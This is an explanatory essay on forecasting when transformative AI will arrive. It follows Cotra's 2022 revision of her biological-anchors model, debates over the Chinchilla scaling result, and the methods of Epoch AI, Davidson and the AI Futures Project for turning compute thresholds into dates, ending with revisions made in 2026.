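Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. One reader asked for the word "median" in the title, in case people concluded that they were safe until 2040. Cotra had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 35 percent.

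She expressed the change for 2036 as a ratio of odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

The new odds are about 0.54 to 1, three times the old odds of about 0.18 to 1. Cotra read this as a likelihood ratio, meaning that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

The ratio depends on the date. For 2050, where her probability rose from 50 to 60 percent, it is only 1.5. This is because the probability of TAI rose from 15 to 35 percent for the years before 2036, but fell from 35 to 25 percent for 2036 to 2050 and from 50 to 40 percent for later dates. Her new considerations thus favoured the years before 2036 over each later period by about three to one, and had little effect on the relative odds of the two later periods.

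A ratio of odds is a likelihood ratio only if both forecasts are about the same event. Cotra had also lowered the bar for what counts as TAI, which raises the probability without any new evidence. If the lower bar alone would have taken her from 15 to 25 percent, everything else took her from 25 to 35 percent, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

### A lower bar for transformative AI

In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Many copies of it would add a huge number of scientists, and technology would advance explosively. By 2022 she thought the process could start one step earlier, once AI automated most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, because faster AI research would soon produce the AI scientists.

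In Cotra's simplified example, human researchers would need ten years from some date to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they had AI systems on that date that made their field progress ten times as fast, they would need one year. Automating AI research would therefore change the world almost as quickly as automating science, so Cotra could base her forecast on the compute needed to automate AI research.

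She expected automating AI research to take less compute for two reasons. A smaller model should be enough, because automating one field is easier than automating all of them. AI research also seemed well suited to short-horizon training. Developers can train on public code, companies' internal code and potentially records of engineers' keystrokes. Code also preserves most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation.

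In her 2020 formula, the computation per subjective second grows in proportion to the number of parameters, P, and the data grow as P^0.8, so the compute requirement grows as P^1.8. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs about 63 times less compute. Shortening the horizon from an hour to a second reduces the requirement by another factor of 3,600. Together, these two changes could lower the threshold by more than five orders of magnitude.

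The revised threshold is for a different event, however. A forecaster who keeps the original event, a tenfold acceleration of growth, can accept Cotra's whole argument without changing their estimate of the compute that event would take with 2020 algorithms. Automated researchers would still bring TAI sooner, because they would improve the algorithms faster.

Some readers doubted that automating the researchers' work would speed up the field so much. One pointed out that compute limits even many small experiments, and the largest ones most, so experiments would take just as long to run without human researchers. If progress sped up threefold instead of tenfold, the ten years in Cotra's example would shrink to a little over three, and automated research would be a poorer stand-in for TAI. Another reader agreed that automated search would find small improvements to network designs and training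 methods, but thought automating the rest of science would need something more.

A third reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research was the kind of "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra did not expect anyone to stumble upon. She answered that coding models already helped with small parts of the work and would take over more and more of it. She thought this could happen quickly, but she didn't expect a long period of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

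### More weight on short horizons

Cotra's 2020 case for long horizons had rested mainly on the need to train a model to be a good learner. Developers might have to do this through meta-learning, in which each training example has the model master something complex from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new type of mathematics. A single example could then take as much subjective time as a person needs to learn the skill. This possibility had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

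Cotra did not revise her forecast because somebody had found a more efficient way to train models. Others cited language models that start translating sentences into French after two examples. But the model already knows both languages, and a bilingual person would see the pattern at once, so the task's horizon is only the time it takes to read the text. Others cited EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from a couple of hours of play each. Cotra replied that it had spent those hours learning facts such as which way the paddle moves, which a person would pick up in 15 to 60 seconds. One reader thought this comparison unfair because the person has years of experience with moving objects.

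She also described results that would count as evidence. One would be a model that trains on several video games and then learns to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours. Another would be a model that does well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

As Cotra had expected, neither had appeared by 2022. If anything, their absence was weak evidence that training a model to learn efficiently takes a lot of compute. She still moved towards short horizons because, with the lower bar for transformative AI, the first transformative models might not need to learn efficiently. Coding models could speed up AI research enormously by doing tasks similar to those in their training data, and more efficient learners could come later.

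Once short horizons seemed more plausible, she made explicit a hypothesis that had been in the background. The GPT-N hypothesis, named after OpenAI's series of language models, assumes that TAI needs about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model has a horizon of about one subjective second. In the 2020 short-horizon hypothesis, probability was spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over horizons from 1 to 1,000 seconds. The middle of that range is about 32 seconds, so the GPT-N threshold is 1.5 OOM lower. On its own, this difference would lower the short-horizon median from 1e31 FLOP to about 3e29.

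Under Cotra's hypothesis, developers could train a model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, as long as the second stage took several orders of magnitude less data than the first. She thought this was the most likely way for the hypothesis to come true.

The 2020 distribution gave a horizon of one to two seconds a probability of only about 2 percent. The short-horizon hypothesis had a weight of 20 percent, and about a tenth of its range, on a logarithmic scale, lies between one and two seconds.

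For example, a forecaster could add GPT-N as a separate anchor with a weight of 20 percent and reduce each of Cotra's 2020 weights by a fifth to make room. Treating each hypothesis as a single point at its median simplifies the arithmetic.

| Hypothesis | Median threshold (FLOP) | Weight in 2020 | Weight with GPT-N added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-N | 3e29 | Not separate | 20% |
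| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20% | 16% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 8% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 30% | 24% |
| Long-horizon, evolution and none of the six | 1e38 or more | 35% | 28% |

The probability that transformative AI needs at most 1e31 FLOP rises from 25 to 40 percent, but the median stays at the medium-horizon hypothesis. A new low anchor can therefore greatly change a forecast for the next 10 or 15 years while barely moving the median.

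### Feedback from investment and automation

The 2020 model extrapolated simple trends in algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and spending. Conversations with the researcher Carl Shulman and work by Davidson convinced Cotra that progress should depend on how much effort goes into it. If AI products make money before TAI arrives, companies will probably invest more in chips and algorithms than the trends imply. Early AI systems may also do part of the research, raising the total effort above what even a larger human workforce could supply.

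All of this brings forward the date when developers reach a threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold for 2020 algorithms. It also overlaps with lowering the bar to automated AI research. If that is the event being forecast, only gains from partial automation before it can bring it closer. The much larger gains afterwards are the reason for choosing that event, so including them in the trends as well would count them twice.

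### Evidence from new models

Cotra's fifth reason was that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had kept improving with scale. Her model had assumed an 80 percent chance that the techniques of 2020 would produce TAI with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. That matches the combined weight of every hypothesis except evolution and "none of the six". Progress could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but didn't, which made her modestly more confident.

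The change should be modest, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a stall within two years had a 20 percent chance if the assumption was false and no chance if it was true. Two years of continued progress would then be 1.25 times as likely if the assumption was true (1 / 0.8). Observing that progress would raise the assumption's probability from 80 to 83 percent (odds of 4:1 to 5:1). If TAI by 2036 depended entirely on the assumption, the probability of TAI by then would rise only from 15 to 15.6 percent.

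Her sixth reason was that progress in Steinhardt's forecasting contest was faster than expected. This shortened her timelines somewhat, though she was unsure how much and thought that perhaps it should have shortened them more. Her framework gave her no prediction to compare with the scores. She joked that applying it to near-term models was like asking how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. She hadn't followed individual capabilities closely and would have deferred to expert forecasters on them.

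One reader argued that the two most surprising results, on MATH and MMLU, came from fairly simple methods and massive compute. If so, the results support the view that scaling works, but they also weaken the case for lowering the bar for transformative AI, because human research effort was not the main constraint.

Even if the benchmarks had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would have raised the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15 percent to only 21 percent. Something else would still have to double the odds to reach 35 percent.

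The dates also rule out GPT-3 as an explanation for the revision. Cotra started her report around May 2019, three months after GPT-2 came out, and finished most of it around July 2020, a month after GPT-3. Her estimate of a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 already took GPT-3 into account, so counting it again in 2022 would have been a mistake. One reader worried that she had fitted the model too closely to what was impressive in 2020, and suggested rebuilding it from 2018 information to see whether it predicted the next two years.

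### The price of compute

The last of Cotra's three reasons for shorter timelines was that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Her input of 1e17 FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of nearly ten. Hadshar lists all three reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| What she had assumed | Correction | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2018 | The A100, released in 2020, did 2 to 3 times as much per dollar | 2.5 |
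| The public rental price, about $1 an hour | Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less | 2.5 |
| Training runs use a third of a chip's maximum speed | They had come to use about half | 1.5 |

Multiplying the three factors gives 9.4. Cotra had expected compute per dollar to double every 2.5 years, so the error equaled about eight years of expected price declines. It shifted the forecast dates by less than eight years because spending and algorithms were also advancing. She thought the 2.5-year doubling had roughly held, so she raised her starting estimate of compute per dollar but kept the same growth rate.

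The correction raised Cotra's forecast for 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. Hadshar compares the corrected forecast with a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records expected 7e17 for 2024. Much of the gap arises because the tournament question asked about retail prices without bulk discounts. By 2023 both forecasts looked inaccurate, but Cotra's was closer.

Cheaper compute slightly affects her 2020 truncation, which depended on what companies could afford, but it doesn't change how many operations TAI needs. At the corrected price, a run of 1e26 FLOP cost about $100 million instead of $1 billion. If companies could have bought that much compute at that price, their failure to build TAI with it was stronger evidence against low thresholds than she had allowed.

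The seven reasons can now be sorted by what each one changed.

| Reason, in Cotra's order | What it changed | Effect on the compute requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bar for TAI | The event | Lower, because the new event is easier |
| Less need for meta-learning | Weights on hypotheses | Lower, through shorter horizons |
| GPT-N anchor | Weights on hypotheses | Lower, through a new hypothesis |
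| Feedback from investment and automation | Inputs used to calculate dates | None |
| Continued scaling | Confidence, after seeing new models | Slightly less weight on very high thresholds |
| Surprising benchmarks | Confidence, after seeing new models | Probably lower, by an unknown amount |
| Price of compute | Inputs used to calculate dates | None directly |

Only the fifth and sixth are responses to what new models could do. The top three came mainly from thinking harder about what abilities the first transformative model would need, and Cotra could have reached them in 2020.

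### The dispute over Chinchilla

Cotra also had reasons for longer timelines, which she considered much weaker. She had expected language models to find more commercial uses by 2022, such as assistants that wrote emails or did simple shopping. One reader suspected that large companies were holding products back for fear of public embarrassment. A slump in technology shares also made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely. DeepMind's Chinchilla study caused the most argument, because several readers thought it was a reason for shorter timelines instead.

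DeepMind's researchers studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of many sizes and found the size that gave the lowest error. Training compute C is proportional to parameters times data, so if the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^b, a and b must add up to one. An earlier study had estimated a at 0.74 and b at 0.26, but DeepMind's estimates were close to 0.5 for both.

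Under the earlier rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Under the new rule, the model and the dataset should both be 3.2 times as large. To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

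Chinchilla led Cotra to raise the exponent on parameter count (P) in her data formula from 0.8 to 1, while she still based the size of her model on the brain. Suppose the old and new formulas give the same amount of data for a model with 3e11 parameters. Her brain-like model has a thousand times as many parameters, so it needs about 250 (1,000^0.8) times as much data under the old formula and 1,000 times as much under the new one. Since the model's size is unchanged, the fourfold increase in data also raises its training compute fourfold, or by 0.6 orders of magnitude.

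One reader found it strange that a more efficient way to train models should lengthen timelines, since developers could still follow the old rule. The reader thought this would make sense only if the forecaster had expected an even better rule by then. Another reader attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about what TAI requires. If it requires a model of a certain size, learning that such a model needs more data raises the compute threshold, but if it requires a certain level of performance, learning how to reach that level more efficiently lowers the threshold.

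If performance is held fixed, the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later attributed to the Chinchilla rule lowers the threshold by about 0.6 OOM. The two approaches move the threshold in opposite directions, by amounts that happen to be similar and are small compared with the width of the whole distribution. The reduction may not be a new update, since Cotra's 2020 threshold arguably already allowed for this gain.

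In *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, Nardo compares the problem to watching a friend run a marathon. The friend reaches halfway in an hour and a half, and then you learn that her shoelaces have been untied all along. You should now expect a faster finish, because her time is more impressive than it looked and she may stop to tie her laces. But if you knew only that her laces were untied, and not her halfway time, you would expect a slower race.

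A forecaster who extrapolates from the abilities of the 2020 to 2022 models has reason to expect more from the same compute after learning that those models were trained inefficiently. Cotra had started from the brain and made little use of the models' abilities, so she had no such extrapolation to revise.

Some readers thought Chinchilla itself was a reason to make the model smaller than the brain. Doubling the data a brain receives might require doubling the length of childhood, which gives an animal more time to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain only needs more energy. If the longer childhood reduces fitness more than the extra energy use does, brains would have evolved to be too large for the amount of data they receive, and a smaller model trained on more data could match them.

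Others replied that the brain may have a better learning algorithm, in which case the balance of size and data that suits a language model is weak evidence about the brain. People also choose what to learn from, while a language model trains on whatever text developers collect. One reader noted that the argument reverses if evolution counts as training, because the brain has then had an enormous amount of data for its size. A larger network also learns more from each new example, which matters if TAI has to learn new things quickly.

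Writing about Chinchilla in 2022, Shah thought that changing only the data requirement in Cotra's model would lengthen its timelines. He was less sure whether the assumed size of the AI model should also change, because the Chinchilla result had little to do with why Cotra chose that size. Cotra's update follows from her assumptions, but it can be criticized for letting one uncertain assumption about size outweigh direct evidence that training needed less compute than before. A forecaster who treats the brain as a rough starting point can give some weight to each approach, and their effects on the forecast would then largely cancel.

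### The shape of the new forecast

Readers soon noticed that Cotra's probabilities rose unevenly. The table shows how much they rose in each period, and the chance of TAI in that period if it had not arrived earlier.

| Period | Added probability | Average per year | Chance if TAI has not arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% |
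| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.8% | 23% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1% | 20% |

The dip between 2026 and 2030 was hard to defend. One reader said the forecast would make much more sense if it reached 10 percent in 2027 or 2028. Another suggested that growth in compute might reach its limits before 2026, which could justify a higher chance in the first few years. Cotra agreed that her figure for 2026 looked a bit too high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but said these intuitions could change from day to day. She had mentioned 2026 only when describing how her forecast had narrowed, and had probably thought about it less carefully than the dates in her main list.

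Her readers also questioned how steeply the yearly chance of TAI fell after 2040. The forecast implied a 23 percent chance of TAI in the four years to 2040 if it had not arrived by 2036, and a 20 percent chance in the following ten years if it had not arrived by 2040. These are equivalent to constant yearly chances of about 6 and 2 percent.

Cotra argued that spending on large training runs was growing rapidly from a low level, so each year added a lot of compute and therefore a lot to the probability of TAI. Companies could not sustain that growth indefinitely without TAI. By the 2040s or 2050s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find further increases difficult, so each year would add less compute and less probability.

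A reader accepted that spending would slow but pointed out that nobody knew when. Such a sharp fall in 2040 would require Cotra to be confident that the slowdown would begin around then. If it might begin at any time between 2030 and 2050, averaging over those dates would turn the sudden drop into a gradual decline. The objection is sound and applies to any forecast that uses a single date for the end of a trend. Cotra expected that further reflection would change some of the figures, but she still didn't think a short period of high annual probability was necessarily a bad sign.

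### Pressures to update too little and too much

Cotra found it stressful to put numbers on her timelines, and thought that "messy psychological stuff" explained much of the variation in the figures people give. She named concern for her reputation as a main pressure towards updating too little. A large change would make people doubt that her earlier views had been reasonable, so she might hold out some hope that those views had been right.

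Other pressures pushed her towards shorter timelines. Most of the people around her already felt that TAI was close, and that belief helped many of them justify careers devoted to AI risk. Her decisions since 2020 also looked better under the new forecast than under the old one. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists, machine-learning researchers and members of the public would probably have said they were too short. She admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been.

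She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI advanced quickly. Worlds in which it advances slowly are harder to picture, because more will have changed before TAI arrives. They are also less gripping, and present decisions matter less in them.

These pressures matter more for a revision like this one than for an update on a benchmark score. When the reasons come from further thought rather than an observation, the forecaster has no predicted outcome to check them against and can easily spend longer on arguments that friends find convincing. A later commenter found it suspicious that Cotra's thinking had moved in the same direction as the mood around her. Her revision did come before the largest change in that mood, which followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

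Cotra did not estimate how strongly each pressure had affected her figures, and she was unsure how much the shorter timelines mattered for her own decisions. Her career plans looked about as good or better under them. The new forecast implied that funders should give more money to work on AI risk, but they already wanted to spend more than they could find good projects for. She mainly expected to be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people.

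## Turning a revised distribution into dates

Several of Cotra's reasons for revising her forecast in 2022 changed her dates but not the amount of compute she thought TAI would need. A date depends on where the threshold lies and on how fast developers approach it. If C(t) is the most effective compute that anyone has used in a training run by year t, then

P(TAI by year t) = P(T ≤ C(t) | E)

This is the updated probability that the threshold lies at or below C(t). Where each order of magnitude (OOM) is equally likely to contain the threshold, the calculation for a single year is simple:

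chance per year = chance per OOM × OOM covered in the year

After the impressive result, the 18-OOM example put 15 percent probability on each of the first three OOM above 1e30 FLOP, 5 percent on each of the next nine, and 10 percent on "no amount suffices". Suppose the largest run at the end of 2026 uses 1e30 effective FLOP.

| Growth in effective compute | OOM a year | Chance in the first year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median date |
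|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | 15% | 56% | 81% | Late 2030 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 8% | 42% | 58% | Early 2034 |
| 1.6-fold a year | 0.2 | 3% | 15% | 30% | End of 2046 |

The beliefs about the threshold are the same in every row, yet the median dates are 16 years apart.

A forecaster who gives each growth rate a one-in-three chance should average the probabilities, which gives 37 percent within five years. Reading the probability off the average growth rate instead gives 45 percent, which is too high because growth beyond the first three OOM adds only a third as much probability per OOM.

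Forecast dates also move when a year passes without TAI. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold in 2027 and TAI does not arrive, the chance that it arrives within the next year rises from 15 to 18 percent, but the median moves from late 2030 to the spring of 2032. Both changes come from ruling out some of the most likely thresholds. The probability on those thresholds shifts to higher ones, which raises the chance for the next year and makes the median later.

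The formula assumes that TAI arrives as soon as somebody has enough compute. If developers need time to learn how to use it, the dates move later. TAI could also arrive without any growth in compute, because a soft truncation leaves some probability on amounts that developers have already reached. That probability was 7.9 percent in the earlier version of the example. With an average delay of ten years, it would add about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of TAI in the next year.

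### The same calculation as a simulation

Forecasters who are unsure of every input usually run a simulation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* draws a threshold T, a rate of algorithmic progress, a path for spending and a path for the price of compute, and repeats this many times. In each run, TAI becomes achievable in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

where A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I is the money spent on the largest training run, and F is the FLOP that a dollar buys. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which this has happened.

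Epoch AI first updated its threshold estimates to reflect the absence of TAI at 1e25 FLOP, using a soft truncation that takes time into account. It treated TAI as a random event that takes a year on average when developers work at the threshold, and about twice as long with a tenth of the compute. It counted eight years without TAI at 1e17 FLOP, two at 1e23 and one at 1e25. On these assumptions, a threshold of 1e23 keeps 0.2 percent of its original probability, one of 1e25 keeps 22 percent and one of 1e30 keeps 95 percent. Each further year without TAI at 1e25 would lower these shares again.

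With its default settings, Epoch AI's model put the probability of TAI at 57 percent by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall view. Until January 2024, it also rescaled the probabilities to total 100 percent by 2100, which assumes that TAI will arrive by then. Rescaling the figures above would raise the probability by 2030 from 57 to 63 percent. A chart of dates should include the possibility that the compute threshold is never reached.

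Those figures imply that if TAI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is about 11 percent until 2030, 5 percent between 2030 and 2050, and 1 percent after that.

### Why the yearly chance may fall

Effective compute grows because companies spend more, chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. Spending has the most obvious limit, since no company can devote more than some share of world output to one training run. At the rates Cotra assumed in 2020, cheaper chips and better algorithms together add about 0.24 OOM a year, so once spending levelled off, growth would be close to the slowest rate in the table above.

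That is why her yearly chance of TAI dropped after 2040. Her readers objected that nobody knows when spending will level off, and a simple example shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of TAI per OOM is constant and a slowdown cuts growth from 1.03 to 0.2 OOM a year. If the slowdown is certain to begin in 2032, the yearly chance falls by four fifths in that year. If it is equally likely to begin in any of ten years, expected growth falls by only about 0.08 OOM each year, and the yearly chance declines gradually.

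Epoch AI's simulation handles this by making the limit uncertain. It calculates spending as

I = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

where S is what spending would be if the trend continued and L is the most that anyone could spend. While S is small, spending follows the trend. When S equals L, spending has reached 63 percent of the limit and is levelling off. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for L runs from 0.014 to 1.5 percent of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. Starting from $60 million in 2022 and growing 63 percent a year, the trend would reach the bottom of that range in about 2033 and the top in about 2043. A forecast that averages over those years has no sudden drop.

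Whether algorithms would keep improving at the same speed matters even more. If efficiency still tripled every year after spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow by about 0.6 OOM a year, and the yearly chance of transformative AI within an OOM that holds 15 percent of the probability would be 9 percent instead of 3 or 4. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress may slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. From this and the steady exponential growth of both compute and METR's time horizon since 2019, they derive that the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, models would reach an 80 percent success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than a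 simple extrapolation implies.

Their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own improvement without more compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to have a milder effect, slowing the trend somewhat while companies partly made up for it by investing more in algorithms. They also thought AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. Kaplan's disclosure that algorithms have driven most recent progress fits the milder view, but it concerns the compute used in training runs, and Anthropic may still have needed much more compute for experiments.

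Spending is also more likely to grow fast if the threshold is low. In 2021 Davidson considered two possibilities for the largest training run by 2036, one costing $100 million and one costing $100 billion, and noted that companies would spend the larger sum only if earlier models had shown promise. A simulation that draws spending and the threshold independently will therefore underestimate the chance of both early and late dates.

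### Whether failure makes the next step more or less likely

In the 18-OOM example, each failure raises the chance that the next OOM will be enough, whereas *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a model in which each failure lowers that chance.

He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort the field has put in and that it has not built AGI. This person could treat the effort as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, p. A long run of failures is then evidence that p is small.

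The classic rule for this problem is Laplace's, which starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With one trial a year, 64 failures by 2020 leave a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the period to 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson replaced it with a more general rule:

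chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and a smaller v makes failures reduce the chance of success faster. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. When each calendar year counts as a trial, Davidson's central choice was an N of 300 and a v of 1. Sixty-four years of failure then lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was weak evidence against it, so someone who thought AGI very unlikely by 2036 must have expected from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

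Davidson also defined trials by compute, counting each 1 percent rise in the size of the largest training run as one trial, so an OOM contains about 231 trials. This raised his central estimate for 2036 to 15 percent because he expected compute to grow quickly. His overall estimate of 8 percent combined the compute version with versions based on years and on researchers' work, along with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible.

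Giving the first OOM a 5 percent chance in both models makes them comparable. In the original 18-OOM example, that is 1 chance in 20, and each failure removes one of the 20 places where the answer could be. In Davidson's rule, N is 20 and v is 1, so each failure adds one to the denominator instead.

| OOM that have failed (n) | Next OOM succeeds, fixed spread: 1/(20 − n) | Next OOM succeeds, unknown success rate: 1/(20 + n) |
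|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 17 | 33.3% | 2.7% |

Splitting each OOM into 231 smaller trials gives the same figures, as long as the total chance of success over the first OOM is still 5 percent. If six OOMs have passed without TAI and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the chance of TAI within ten years is 74 percent with the fixed spread and 29 percent with the unknown success rate.

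The fixed spread gives such a high figure because the forecaster decided at the start that there was a 90 percent chance of success by 1e42 FLOP, so most of the probability has to fall before that end point. Davidson's rule has no end point and gives only a 49 percent chance of success over the same 18 OOM. He lists the lack of an end point as a weakness of his framework, since it cannot express the belief that some amount of compute would very probably be enough.

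The choice therefore depends on whether there is a good reason to believe in an upper limit. Someone who accepts Cotra's evolution hypothesis as a soft limit has such a reason and should use something closer to the fixed spread. Davidson's rule is better for someone who thinks biological anchors are no evidence about machines, since they know little more than the person in isolation. The rule can also use an anchor in a weaker way. In one variant, Davidson started counting at 1e21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, and assumed a 50 percent chance of success by the time compute reached the evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP. That gives a little under 5 percent for the first OOM, almost the same as in the example.

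Failures alone will not distinguish the two models for a long time. Six failures in a row had a probability of 70 percent under the fixed spread and 76 percent under the unknown success rate, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in both models would now give the next OOM a 5.4 percent chance of success, hardly more than at the start. Partial successes are more informative, but Davidson's framework leaves them out. He acknowledged that it ignores how close existing systems are to AGI, which many people consider the most important evidence.

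A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the framework, called it useless because AI research has no clear first trial whose chance of success could be used to estimate that of later trials. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because they serve to generate a probability distribution over the total effort required, which one can judge directly. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave a much lower chance of success at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his own model's.

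### A threshold taken from measured progress

The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, starts from what existing systems can do. In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the group argues that trends in test results are now better evidence about the compute requirement than comparisons with the brain.

Its calculation has three steps. First, the forecasters use the models released so far to relate a measure of capability to effective compute. They then guess what value of the measure would correspond to an automated coder, and extend the trend to find how much effective compute models would need to reach it. Finally, they simulate how fast effective compute will grow. Growth slows if companies run short of chips, money or staff, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The number of OOMs per year therefore changes during the simulation, whereas it is constant in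 the table at the start of this section.

This replaces a distribution over 22 orders of magnitude with a much narrower one, but the dates now depend on the shape of the trend, which is also uncertain. The group assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less additional compute than the last. One reader found that if every doubling took the same amount, the automated coder would not arrive until 2042. The group's 2025 model put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the new model moved it to about 2032. Most of that change came from a better account of how automation speeds up research, and less of it from new evidence.

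By August 2026, the group preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. With no AI assistance the uplift is 1, so Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which companies would no longer need human engineers, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. Today's uplift is hard to measure, and the answer is sensitive to it. METR had found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, and an uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4, which would move it to September 2027.

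The group also estimated the threshold from revenue. Annual revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the three estimates are not independent, because the same person chose the parameters for all of them and they all depend on the same estimate of how fast effective compute is growing.

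### The revisions of 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The threshold was still based on time horizons, and two months earlier Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the longest measured time horizon.

The forecasters also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario they had published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which would delay the transition unless automation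 compensated.

By August, the three forecasters had these dates for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast has the shape that a slowdown in inputs would produce. His 10th percentile is two and a half years before his median, while his 90th is more than 40 years after it.

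In November the group moved its forecasts for AI that could replace the best human researchers, a later milestone than the automated coder, to 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. This applies truncation to whole futures instead of thresholds. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the median date moved later. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI performs, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

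METR's finding affects both inputs to the basic formula. At twice the old pace, developers cover twice as many OOM a year, which would double the yearly chance even if beliefs about the threshold stayed the same. If AI caused the speed-up, the threshold for automating research is also lower than the forecasters had thought, because existing models are closer to it.

Filtering the simulations treats the 1.7 as a fact, although the evidence for it is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimates of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Suppose a forecaster had given 4 percent to a true speed-up of 1.7 or more, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that METR would report one mistakenly if the truth was lower. After the report, the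 probability that the speed-up is real is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 29 percent

That is a sevenfold increase, but most of the probability is still on the slower futures that the filter discards. The large speed-up would become the more likely explanation only if the forecaster put the chance of a mistaken report below about 4 percent.

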